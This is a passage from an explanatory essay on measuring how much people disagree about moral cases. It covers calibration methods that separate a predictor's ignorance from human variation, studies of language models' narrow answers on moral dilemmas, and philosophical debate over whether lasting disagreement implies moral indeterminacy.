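Pairs of answers give the average vote share in a group of stories and the variance, but very different groups can have the same average and variance. Suppose everyone says "wrong" to 32% of the stories, everyone says "fine" to another 32%, and people are evenly split on the other 36%. The average is again 50% and the variance again 0.16, so pairs of answers look the same as in the earlier group, where half the stories were at 90% and half at 10%. Three answers per story would not distinguish the groups either, since all three people would agree 73% of the time in both. Four answers would, because two-to-two splits occur in 13.5% of the stories in the new group and 4.9% in the earlier one.

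Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of answers. Their predictor outputs a mixture of vote shares, such as "half at 90%, half at 10%", instead of a single share. It is higher-order calibrated if, among the cases that receive a given mixture, the real vote shares follow that mixture. When the ensemble formula is then applied to the mixture, the average entropy equals the true human variation averaged over those cases, and the disagreement term measures how far their vote shares lie from the overall average. The proof requires no assumptions about how people's answers depend on the case.

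The guarantee covers only the average, not each case. In the group with 36% even splits, the entropy is 1 for the stories that divide people evenly and 0 for the rest, so the average is 0.36 even though no single story has that entropy.

The number of answers needed per case depends on the measure of variation. Two are enough for Brier entropy, 4*p*(1 − *p*), because its average depends only on the mean and variance of the vote shares. That average is 0.36 for both groups of stories. The average Shannon entropy, which the ensemble formula uses, is 0.47 for one group and 0.36 for the other, so two answers per case cannot determine it, and greater accuracy requires more answers. Recovering the mixture itself takes even more. For yes-or-no questions, using *k* answers per case adds an error of up to 1/√*k*, so halving that bound takes four times as many answers.

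The number of cases needed can also be large. To guarantee an estimate of Brier entropy to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 74,000 cases with two answers each, for every group of cases that the model treats alike. A developer would need far fewer in practice, because average Brier entropy is twice the proportion of pairs that disagree, and about 400 pairs are enough to estimate the entropy to within 0.1. But the theorem's requirement rises quickly when there are more possible answers, because it grows with the number of ways the answers can combine. Ignoring order, there are six possible combinations for five yes-or-no answers and 2,002 for five answers from a list of ten.

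One of the two procedures in the paper leaves the original model unchanged. The developer groups cases by the model's predictions, collects several answers to each of a sample of cases, and replaces each group's prediction with the vote shares observed in that group. Ahdritz and colleagues tried this on the photographs that Johnson and colleagues had used. The average error in estimating human variation was 0.307 with two answers per image, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with 50. An ensemble of eight models had an error of 0.308. On photographs of faces labelled for emotion, the error fell from 0.349 with two answers to 0.041 with ten.

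Two answers did no better than an ensemble here, though pairs had done much better for Johnson and colleagues, because the two papers measured different things. Johnson and colleagues estimated a variance, which pairs determine, while Ahdritz and colleagues estimated Shannon entropy. Two answers to a yes-or-no question can only produce an observed vote share of 0, 50 or 100%, and for the stories at 90% and 10% the average entropy of those shares is 0.18 instead of the true 0.47. The good results with many answers also call for some caution, because the experiments treated the annotators of each image as the whole population, and ten people are a small sample of everyone who might judge a face.

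The method also identified the individual images with the most model ignorance relative to human variation. Most showed objects from unusual angles or closely cropped, and people recognised them easily. The images with the most human variation were mostly blurred or ambiguous, although one was a clear picture of a cat in someone's arms that still divided the annotators. A developer who wanted to improve the model would collect more pictures taken from unusual angles, not more blurred ones.

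Methods that learn from human disagreement also measure it better on text. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the new models' estimates of human variation correlated with annotator disagreement at 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.36 for the best alternative, an ensemble-based method. The estimates tracked disagreement only where the training data recorded it.

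### Moral data

Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Ahdritz and colleagues tested moral judgments, and later attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in moral data used other methods. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) applied the ensemble formula to language models' choices in moral dilemmas. They randomly switched off parts of each model while it answered, in effect creating many slightly different versions of it. This increased total entropy, mainly through disagreement between the versions, and brought the models' choices closer to human preferences. The paper also reports that confidence varied more among the 32 models tested than among the nine moral dimensions.

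The closer match may simply reflect less extreme answers, since language models tend to be nearly certain where people are divided. The match doesn't show that the disagreement term measured what the models had failed to learn about people. The researchers created the disagreement by adding noise, and all versions of a model share the mistakes from its training.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) applies the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to more than 250,000 moral-foundation labels from nearly 700 annotators. But its statistical model assumes that every text has a single true label, so it treats disagreement among annotators as error. With enough annotators, the model would assign one label a probability close to 1, even if the population were permanently divided.

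The assumption also affects what counts as a good prediction. Skorski and Landowska found that people missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, while language models missed 19.4%. In some examples, a language model marked moral content where no annotator had. An independent expert reviewed a selection of texts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and sided with the models in most cases. When a model correctly detects moral content that annotators missed, its output is still an error if the aim is to predict what annotators will say.

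A proper test could use the 1,618 real moral dilemmas that Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected, each with a distribution of human judgments. One pair of answers from each dilemma would be enough to detect a typical gap of about 11 points between a predictor and the vote shares, and more pairs would reveal smaller gaps.

Forum verdicts are less suitable because commenters can read one another. Suppose people are evenly split on every anecdote, but the second commenter copies the first one time in five. The two then agree on "wrong" 30% of the time instead of 25%, and the covariance between their verdicts is 0.05 instead of 0. A predictor that correctly output 0.5 for every anecdote would appear to be off by about 22 percentage points.

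### Two answers from the same person

Neither paper covers asking the same person twice, so the following extension is a new derivation. It further divides human variation into settled disagreement between people and wavering within each person.

Suppose each person has a fixed probability *q* of saying "yes" to a given case, and answers afresh each time. The vote share *p* is the average of *q* over everyone. Two different people both say "yes" with probability *p*², but one person says "yes" twice with a probability equal to the average of *q*², which is larger if people differ. For cases that a model treats alike, this gives:

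ignorance = covariance between two people's answers

settled disagreement = covariance between one person's two answers − covariance between two people's answers

wavering = total variance − covariance between one person's two answers

The three add up to the total variance, which is 0.25 for any group where half the answers are "yes". The table shows them for four groups of cases where a model outputs 0.5.

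| Vote shares | People | Covariance, two people | Covariance, same person | Ignorance | Settled disagreement | Wavering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 90%, half 10% | Never change their answer | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Half 90%, half 10% | All waver equally | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| All 50% | Never change their answer | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| All 50% | All waver equally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

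Real groups will lie between these extremes. On the kidney pair that split respondents 52.9% to 47.1%, average instability was 13.6%. Taken at face value, this means wavering accounted for between 27% of the variation (if a few people wavered a lot) and 47% (if everyone wavered a little), and settled disagreement accounted for the rest.

The calculation fails if people remember their first answer and repeat it to be consistent, because their wavering will then be counted as conviction. It will also count a lasting change of mind between the two questions as wavering. A developer therefore needs to leave a gap long enough for people to forget the case but too short for many of them to reconsider it, and may have to disguise the repeated question.

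Two easier methods give partial evidence. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) added a component to a language model that learns each annotator's habits, which improved its predictions of individual moral labels. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from stable differences between annotators, though someone with stable habits across many texts may still answer any one of them inconsistently. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) records how sure individual commenters sound, separately from how controversial the case is. A commenter who can't reach a judgment counts as uncertain, and one who leans toward a verdict but admits others are possible counts as somewhat uncertain. This method needs only one comment per person, but people can sound certain and still answer differently a month later.

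### New kinds of case

All these guarantees apply only to cases like those for which the developer collected answers. Suppose a predictor has learned from stories about manners and friendship, and a developer has used thousands of pairs of answers to confirm that people are evenly split wherever it outputs 0.5. If the predictor then outputs 0.5 for the car with failed brakes, its estimated ignorance is zero. The actual vote share for the car could still be 95%, because none of the pairs came from a case of that kind.

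A few unusual cases among the pairs would barely change the result. Suppose a predictor gives 50% for all 1,000 cases, and the vote share is 50% in 990 of them and 95% in the other ten. The mean squared gap is about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of 4.5 points, even though the predictor is off by 45 points on those ten cases.

Jiménez and colleagues list such a change in the kind of case as a separate source of ignorance, and Ahdritz and colleagues leave open how to detect it. Some methods instead measure how far a new case lies from the training data. As Hoarau notes, the resulting scores for ignorance may have no upper limit or theoretical justification, but they can at least rank cases. A developer could use that ranking to choose a few hundred unfamiliar cases and have two people judge each one. This would reveal large errors but not small ones.

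### What a correct vote share leaves open

A predictor can be right about the vote share and have no measurable ignorance even when the question has a definite answer that many people get wrong. For example, a short proof shows that 0.999…, with nines that go on forever, equals 1. Suppose 55% of people say it is less than 1. A well-trained predictor would output 0.55, and the covariance between two people's answers would be zero, so the formulas would assign all the remaining uncertainty to human variation.

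In these methods, "human variation" includes mistakes and guesses as well as considered disagreement. So even if a predictor is exactly right that 55% of people would tell the car to swerve, that split alone doesn't show that there is no fact about what the car should do.

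## Do current language models reproduce human disagreement?

If a developer asks a general-purpose language model 60 times whether the car with failed brakes should swerve, the proportion of "yes" answers looks like a vote share. For many models from 2023, that proportion was far from 0 or 1 on difficult moral questions. Newer models mostly give the same answer each time, even on questions that divide people.

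Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 language models a survey called MoralChoice, in which each scenario has two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 were ambiguous, such as one in which a terminally ill woman in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The researchers presented each ambiguous scenario in six forms (three wordings, each with the actions in both orders), collected ten answers to each form, and averaged the results.

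Most models nearly always chose the better action in the clear scenarios. Most were uncertain in the ambiguous ones, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, split their answers about 80 to 20 on average.

A model can split evenly between two actions for reasons unrelated to the moral question. If it always picks the first action listed, it will choose each action half the time in every scenario, because each comes first in half the forms of the question. Scherrer and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency separately and found it in some of the smallest models. They had no human vote shares for the ambiguous scenarios, so it's unclear whether the models' splits match people's. An 80 to 20 split in the scenario about the dying woman would be too confident if people were evenly divided, but about right if four in five would refuse.

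Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, retested 302 of the ambiguous scenarios on 22 mostly newer models. Nineteen models leaned toward keeping the moral rule at stake, and most companies' newer releases leaned further that way. The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios and classified both human and model answers as for breaking the rule, against breaking it, or divided (40% to 60% in favor). GPT-4o mini matched the human class most often, on 13 of the 20 scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on ten. The human classes are rough because each participant saw only one of up to four versions of a scenario.

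### Forum dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with many more human verdicts. They took posts from the forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong, had a language model retell each one in neutral words, and kept the 7% that the model no longer recognised as forum posts. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", about 32 per dilemma. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then calculated

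gap = |share of people saying "acceptable" − share of the model's answers saying "acceptable"|

The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models, which did best, and 0.22 for a panel that drew its answers from all the models. The models came close to human judgments on dilemmas where at least 90% of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. A gap of 0.34 means, for example, that 84% of a model's answers are "acceptable" when half of people's are. In these dilemmas, a model's answers often clustered on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

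Chance explains a small part of this pattern. Two separate samples of 32 answers differ by 0.10 on average when the population is evenly divided, and by about 0.04 when 95% of it agrees. So even a perfect model would show a larger gap on contested dilemmas, but one much smaller than 0.34.

Telling the models to answer as forum members of a certain age and gender did not close the gap. Personas can also exaggerate differences between people. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's answers to Moral Machine dilemmas differed sharply between a conservative and a progressive persona, while real conservatives and progressives answered similarly.

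Russo and colleagues had more success with values. They used the reasons people gave to estimate how often each of 60 values, such as honesty or autonomy, comes up for a given topic. Before each answer, they drew a few of these values at random and told the model to judge by them. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most contested dilemmas. The lower overall average indicates that the models did not simply become erratic everywhere, although random values do make answers vary, which helps on any evenly divided dilemma.

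The average gap of 0.05 is surprisingly small. With 32 answers per dilemma, sampling error alone would produce an average gap of about 0.07, even for a model whose probabilities matched the recorded splits exactly. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 64 answers. Perhaps the contested dilemmas attracted more comments than the rest.

### Kidney patients

John Dickerson and colleagues report a similar lack of variation in *Who Gets the Kidney?*. They asked language models to choose between patients in 14 pairs who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and repeated the whole set 60 times with each model. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% for Llama 3.3, the lowest of the models, and 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the highest.

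For a model, "the majority" here must mean its own most common answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike most people, preferred patients with fewer dependents. If its figure had been measured against the human majority, reversing the human choice on even one pair in 14 would have put it above 7%. The low percentages therefore show that the models were consistent, but not whether they agreed with people.

The language models that Dickerson and colleagues tested often did not reproduce human disagreement. The tests included pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' study of repeated choices. When one patient had the stronger claim in every respect, the models chose as people did. But on several contested pairs, most models consistently favored the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain, and less to time already spent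 waiting.

The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they could, though people often do. Replacing the coin-flip option with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

Fine-tuning helped with some of this. The researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen3 14B, correctly predicted 58% of choices before fine-tuning and 77% after. A simple decision tree trained on the same decisions reached 78%, so the language model's general knowledge gave it no advantage here.

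In a version with the coin, the models learned to flip it, but apparently at the wrong times. More than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not teach the models when indecision is appropriate.

That conclusion needs a benchmark. Suppose people flip a coin on 30% of decisions, and when they flip depends on the person, not the patients. If a model given only information about the patients flips at the same rate, 70% of its flips will still fall on decisions where the person didn't flip, and it will miss 70% of the decisions where the person did. Comparing how often people and models flip on each pair of patients would be more informative.

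### Close to the average

Tests based on the Moral Machine can make models look more successful. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* covers 75 model configurations with between 270 million and a trillion parameters. The distance it measures between a model's average preferences (AMCEs) and people's is

*D* = √[sum over the nine factors of (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²]

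The distance between models and people scales as parameter count to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large is about 21% closer to people. Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters.

A small distance *D* does not show that a model reproduces human disagreement. Suppose 75% of people spare the younger group in every dilemma about age, which gives an AMCE of 0.50. A model that always spares the young in three quarters of these dilemmas and always spares the old in the rest also has an AMCE of 0.50, so age adds nothing to *D*. Yet the model always gives the same answer to a given dilemma, and in a quarter of the dilemmas that answer opposes the human majority. The study gave most models 10,000 different dilemmas, and *D* does not depend on whether a model would answer any of them the same way again.

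*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports a survey experiment on affordable housing in which one model, Phi, had average answers close to the human averages across 27 groups of responses. But Phi's answers did not vary at all in at least half of those groups.

### Why the answers narrow

Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given some models firm views, which carried over to ambiguous scenarios. Later evidence fits that suspicion. *SimBench* (2025) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training made models match people's answers better on questions where people mostly agree, but worse on the most divisive ones. The effect switched from positive to negative at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-option question is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

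In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) traced the effect through OLMo 2, whose developers release every stage of its training. The researchers asked the model to produce answers in set proportions, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured error as total variation, the proportion of answers that would have to change to match the target. The average error grew at every stage after pretraining, from 0.24 to 0.44.

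A model can sometimes describe the proportions correctly even when its own answers don't match them. When Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a 70 to 30 target, it answered A in all 200 attempts, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, the average error was 0.46 when they had the model answer as 100 different people and 0.22 when they asked it once for the distribution of answers.

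Models can narrow the range of human answers so much that they leave out whole populations' views. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a model answered "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents to one survey question, although the Kenyans among them averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale.

Preference training is probably not the only reason language models' answers vary less than people's, because any system designed to guess individual answers does best by always giving the majority's answer. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) found that a conventional statistical method kept 72% of the variance in people's answers, within the range for language models (67% to 85%). Removing the safety training from two models made one model's answers more varied and the other's less varied.

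The most recent models in any of these comparisons are from April 2026. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, ran 50 models through 258 psychology experiments, some of them on moral judgment. Each model's repeated answers varied so little that the researchers instead asked the models to state the distribution of human answers. The best model's error on text experiments was 0.10, where 0 is a perfect match, while two halves of the human participants differed by 0.05. Larger models did better, but among models with public weights, newer ones did no better than older ones of the same size. These figures combine moral judgment with other topics, so they don't show how well the best models can estimate how people split on a contested moral question.

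### Should one model resemble a population?

It may seem unfair to expect a single model to reproduce a population's disagreements, since nobody expects that of one person. In Boerstler and colleagues' study, people who repeatedly judged the same contested pair of patients gave their usual answer about 86% of the time. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time is more consistent than they were.

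Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a deployed system's answers are distributed like human judgments, not treating the model as a population. They consider this the relevant comparison wherever people query one system repeatedly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, are more cautious, using the comparison to diagnose a lack of variety without arguing that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the range of human opinion. They note that users value consistency, but that a model that gives millions of people the same advice on a divisive question pushes them all in one direction.

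Random advice would be a poor remedy, because two people with the same problem would get opposite answers by chance and neither would learn that others disagree. Russo and colleagues point out that users often see only one reply, and suggest that this reply could present several moral perspectives.

A moral predictor is a simpler case because its task is to output what people would say. A developer can ask it what share of people would give each answer and check its estimates against a survey, whether or not its own choices vary. Those choices may not be predictions. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, models' decisions about reporting a wrongdoer followed their judgments of what was right more closely than their predictions of what people do. A model might choose to report a friend every time and still correctly estimate that half of people would.

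In their main comparisons, Dickerson and colleagues asked the model to choose a patient, and Russo and colleagues asked it to judge the behavior itself. Neither study asked for such estimates. Their results are good evidence that a developer should not treat how often a model makes a choice as the share of people who would make it, but weaker evidence about how well the models can estimate human opinion.

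### When the models agree and people do not

Small models trained on human labels tend to diverge on the cases that divide people, but general-purpose language models can agree on such cases. Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote 2,262 situations in which someone wants advice about two possible actions. Ten people chose between the actions, and 25 models wrote their advice 20 times each. When the people split about evenly, on average more than 91% of a model's replies favored the same action. The researchers also took one reply from each of ten models of different families, and on average more than 83% of these recommended the same action. In ten coin tosses, the more common side would come up 62% of the time on average.

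Some of this agreement may be less wrong than it looks. The prompt required the models to choose one action, and ten people are a small sample. About one sample in ten from a population divided 70 to 30 will split five to five, so the models may sometimes have matched a real majority that did not show up in the sample. The situations also concern traits such as empathy and assertiveness, and not all of them raise moral questions.

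But models also agreed with one another in MoralChoice. Across the ambiguous scenarios, the preferences of GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated at 0.75 or higher with one another, but at 0.28 or lower with those of a second group of mostly open models. All four preferred refusing to help the dying mother. Scherrer and colleagues tentatively attribute the agreement to preference training, though similar training text could also contribute.

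Such agreement can mislead a developer as badly as divergence can. Suppose 52% of people would tell the car to swerve. If five predictors had independent errors of the size assumed earlier (a standard deviation of five points), they would split on this case 87% of the time, so a unanimous "yes" would suggest that a clear majority of people favor swerving. If shared training raises every estimate by 15 points, the estimates center on 67%, and all five predict "yes" 99.8% of the time, so the developer would mistake a nearly even split among people for a clear majority.

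Adding more models helps little if they make the same mistakes. When *n* estimates are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent estimates:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared a panel of nine models with 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between the models was 0.44, which made the panel equivalent to two independent models. The total variation distance between the panel's votes and the people's rose from 0.19 on the third of items with the least human disagreement to 0.35 on the third with the most. Part of that increase was unavoidable because nine votes can give only a rough picture of a divided population, but the paper also attributes it to models making the same errors and converging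 on one answer.

A few human answers can reveal disagreement that a larger panel of models would miss. If 52% of people favor swerving, there is a 99% chance that a random sample of 20 will include at least five who oppose it. If 95% favor it, the chance is about 0.3%.

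## Does lasting disagreement show that there is no determinate answer?

A developer who has surveyed enough people to be sure that they split over the car with failed brakes may be tempted to conclude that the question has no answer. The split alone can't establish this, as the example of 0.999… showed. A more careful argument starts from people who still disagree after they have learned the facts and thought the matter through:

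1. Informed and reflective people still give different verdicts on the case.
2. Neither side need be mistaken.
3. Therefore the concept does not settle the case.

Everyday moral disagreements are weak evidence for this argument, because ignorance and bias explain so many of them. Vasile (2010), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Indeterminacy*, follows the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau in treating disagreement among fully informed, rational people as the real challenge for anyone who believes in moral truths. Nobody has observed such people, so the argument's first premise is hard to test.

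### Do moral splits survive information and reflection?

The experiments described so far give only indirect evidence. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney study, most people stuck to their opposed choices when questioned repeatedly over two weeks, but judging a case repeatedly is different from hearing and answering the other side's reasons. Few participants in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study said that reflection or discussion had changed their mind, either because their views were robust or because few of them had thought very hard.

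Some disagreements are less settled than they look. Support for a car that ignores age varied widely with how researchers worded the options, which suggests that many people had not finished thinking about the question.

A proper test would follow the same people through a period of deliberation. Suppose 55 of 100 people favor swerving at first. They read the best case for each side, question one another, and answer again in private a month later. If 55 still favor swerving, the researcher needs to check whether they are the same people, because 20 may have switched in each direction. If 95 now favor it, perhaps the question had an answer that many people had missed, or perhaps a few confident speakers persuaded the rest. Running many separate groups would help distinguish these two explanations. If half the groups converged on "swerve" and the other half on "stay", their agreement would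 depend more on who was in each group than on the arguments.

Even a good experiment could not show that the conflicting judgments are stable, which is what the argument needs. Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, calls a moral judgment stable if the person would keep it through every further change they regard as an improvement, such as learning a relevant fact or removing an inconsistency. No study can test every such change, so researchers can show only that a disagreement has survived the tests so far. Gamester also thinks it is far from obvious that disagreements no inquiry could resolve are widespread.

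### Can both sides be free of mistake?

Crispin Wright has proposed a test for whether disagreement on a subject must involve a fault. If two cameras produce incompatible pictures of the same scene, at least one malfunctioned or somebody used it badly. If moral judgment records independent facts in a similar way, then whenever two people disagree, at least one must have gone wrong in forming a view, through prejudice, ignorance or a slip in reasoning. Wright calls this condition cognitive command. A subject meets it if we can know, without examining particular disputes, that every disagreement involves such a fault, except those due to vagueness or to one person demanding more evidence than another (Wright 2001, *On Being in a Quandary*).

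If two people add up the same column of figures and get different totals, one of them has presumably made a mistake. Wright doubts that the same holds for moral disagreements. In *Truth in Ethics* (1995), he gives the moral status of animals, suicide and mercy killing as examples of questions on which people may disagree without any failure of reasoning or knowledge. He does not infer that moral claims can never be true. A moral claim might be true because people can justify it and could still justify it however much more they learned.

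This makes the second premise plausible, but it is easy to overestimate the support. Failing to find a fault on either side of a dispute does not show that there is none, since people often fail to notice their own biases. People can also reason well and still be wrong. Suppose two detectives read the same thin file, and one thinks it narrowly incriminates the butler while the other thinks it narrowly clears him. Both may have reasoned carefully, even though there is a fact about whether he did it and one of them is wrong.

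Wright gives a short proof that seems to extend this point to every disagreement. Suppose Ana believes that the car should swerve and Ben believes that this is not so.

1. Assume that neither of them is mistaken.
2. If the car should swerve, Ben is mistaken, which contradicts the assumption. So it is not the case that the car should swerve.
3. But then Ana is mistaken, which also contradicts the assumption.
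4. So it is not the case that neither of them is mistaken.

The proof never mentions cars or morality, and would work just as well for a dispute about whether snails are delicious.

A realist can accept the result and add that one of the two is wrong, even if nobody could ever find out which. If the realist is right, the second premise is false, and disagreement is no evidence that the concept leaves the case open. But the realist must then accept that there may be a fact nobody is able to judge. This is hard to believe about snails, because it makes little sense to say that they are delicious in a way no human being could appreciate. It is less clear whether this is also hard to believe about morality. Wright allows that moral truth could escape careful thinkers if it depended on the will of God or on an incalculable sum of social benefits, but says that many people would find the idea as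 strange for morality as for comedy.

One kind of relativist replies that Ana and Ben are each right by their own standards. When Ana says "should", she means something like "is best by standards that put the number of lives first", while Ben's standards put a driver's duty to the passenger first. In that case Ben never denied what Ana asserted, and the proof does not apply. Wright objects that the dispute would then be like one person saying "I am tired" and another replying "Well, I am not". Ben can agree that swerving is best by Ana's standards and still insist that the car should not swerve.

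Even if this relativist is right, the argument's conclusion does not follow. Ana's and Ben's standards each give a definite answer, so there are two concepts that each settle the case, rather than one that leaves it open. A predictor would then need to know whose standard to apply. Assigning standards to whole cultures, so that disputes between cultures are faultless and disputes within a culture are not, does not help. Reichardt (2015), in *Disagreement, Cognitive Command, and the Indexicality of Moral Truth*, uses Wright's test to argue that this distinction is incoherent. The 55 people who would swerve and the 45 who would not may also all belong to the same culture.

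Other relativists want to allow for real disagreement in which nobody is at fault. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel asks whether two people could disagree in this way about whether Picasso was a better artist than Matisse. Kölbel presents a simple argument that they could not, then defends a form of relativism that rejects one of the argument's premises.

Wright's own solution, in 2001, was to accept that the proof shows "neither is mistaken" to be false, but not to conclude that at least one of Ana and Ben is mistaken. That conclusion follows in standard logic, but Wright borrows a stricter rule from intuitionist mathematics, on which ruling out a claim's denial doesn't always establish the claim. To say that Ana or Ben has made a mistake about something people could know, we would need some reason to think that the mistake could be found, and in some disputes we have none. Wright calls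 a question a quandary for someone who doesn't know the answer, how to find it, or whether it can be found.

On this view, we can say only that we have no warrant for calling either side mistaken, which is weaker than saying that neither is. The conclusion weakens in the same way, from "there is no determinate answer" to "we have no warrant for believing that there is one". In *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, Wright (2021) reports that most theorists now reject faultless disagreement as incoherent, and he re-examines the defenses of it based on relativism and on intuitionist logic.

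### Uncertain or indeterminate?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejects the inference from lasting disagreement to indeterminacy. In *Objectivity and Truth*, Dworkin (1996) imagines someone who has weighed the arguments about abortion and finds neither side stronger. This person can say "I am uncertain" without further argument, and can consistently add that one side must be right. Someone who calls the question indeterminate is claiming that neither side is right. That is a third answer, which needs reasons just as the other two do, and the lack of a convincing answer is not enough to support it.

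Dworkin gives an example of an adequate reason for calling a question indeterminate. He thinks Picasso was a greater artist than Braque, but neither greater than Beethoven nor exactly as great. He bases this on a theory that artistic achievement is a response to a particular tradition, so that only rough comparisons make sense between traditions. He admits that the theory may be wrong, but it is an argument about art, and someone who thinks a moral question is indeterminate likewise needs a moral argument. For instance, anyone who thinks there was no right answer for Antigone, who had to choose between burying her brother and obeying the king, must reject utilitarianism, because a utilitarian would say that one of her options had the better consequences, even if nobody can now tell which.

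The difference between being uncertain and believing there is no right answer affects what people should do. Dworkin cites the Catholic Church's argument that anyone unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because it would be terrible if the fetus turned out to be one. This argument may move someone who is uncertain, but it has no force for someone convinced that there is no right answer, because on that view the fetus could not turn out to be a person. In *No Right Answer?*, an earlier article about law, Dworkin also rejected attempts to infer from controversy or vague wording that a legal case has no right answer.

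In *A Reply to Ronald Dworkin's Critique of Moral Skepticism*, Tormin argues that Dworkin caricatures the other side and demands more support for indeterminacy than for right answers. According to Tormin, a careful skeptic accepts indeterminacy only after examining the arguments, and sees that either choice would sacrifice something valuable and leave something to regret. Tormin also says that the limits of human reason call for modesty. The complaint about unequal demands seems unfair, because Dworkin says repeatedly that all three answers need the same amount of support. Regret doesn't show that there is no right answer, because people can regret what they lost by making the right choice. Modesty supports admitting that we don't know the answer at least as well as it supports concluding that there isn't one.

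Shafer-Landau raised a different problem, which Vasile discusses at length. If a case is indeterminate, people who knew all the morally relevant facts should know that too, and so should agree that it has no determinate answer instead of continuing to disagree. One response is that moral truths depend on what such people would conclude, so there is no prior fact about indeterminacy for them to know. Without some such response, agreement that either choice is acceptable seems a better sign of an open concept than lasting conviction on both sides.

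Lasting disagreement may still be evidence of indeterminacy. Suppose a philosopher believes on other grounds that one hard moral question in ten is indeterminate, and that informed people are four times as likely to keep disagreeing about an indeterminate question as about a determinate one. Finding lasting disagreement about a particular question then raises the odds that it is indeterminate from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, or a probability of about 31%. But the philosopher needs a reason for the figure of four, and if Shafer-Landau's worry is right, the true figure could be below one. Any estimate of this ratio depends on what indeterminacy is and why it would make people disagree.

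### What moral indeterminacy might consist in

Philosophers usually approach this question through a series of cases that differ very slightly. In an example from Miriam Schoenfield, which Gamester discusses, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes. It is unclear whether he may look away for thirty seconds, or thirty-one. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts how many people would call each lapse wrong: 2% for five seconds, 55% for thirty and 99% for five minutes. Whether it has captured the concept of wrongness or only people's opinions depends on what, if anything, is unsettled about the thirty-second case.

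According to Timothy Williamson, nothing is indeterminate. There is an exact point at which looking away becomes wrong, but nobody can know where it lies. J. Robert G. Williams explains the reasoning in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017). The boundary of a word like "heap" depends on how the whole community uses it, and would move if a few distant speakers used it slightly differently. So even someone with a true belief about the boundary could easily have been wrong, and a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. If Williamson is right, the predictor has learned only opinions. The vote share passes 50% just below thirty seconds, but the boundary could easily lie elsewhere.

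Williamson's explanation may not fit moral words. If another community called people with slightly more hair "bald", we would probably say their word had a slightly different meaning. If they were more relaxed than we are about what counts as "wrong", we would say they disagreed with us, as in the Twin Earth argument. So the meaning of "wrong" seems to stay the same through small changes in how people apply it. If so, the word's boundary does not move with use, and Williamson can no longer explain in this way why nobody can know where it lies.

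A second account attributes the indeterminacy to language. "Bald" could stand for many precise properties, such as having fewer than 50,000 hairs or fewer than 49,999, and nothing in how people use the word selects one of them. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, defends a similar view of "wrong". Sud has to explain how the word's meaning can be unsettled yet stay the same when people apply the word a little differently. Sud proposes that its reference depends on its role in practical thought, such as guiding blame, rather than on which acts people apply it to. Several precise properties could fit that role equally well. Sud admits that a moral realist must then accept a great many precise moral properties, which some may find unattractive.

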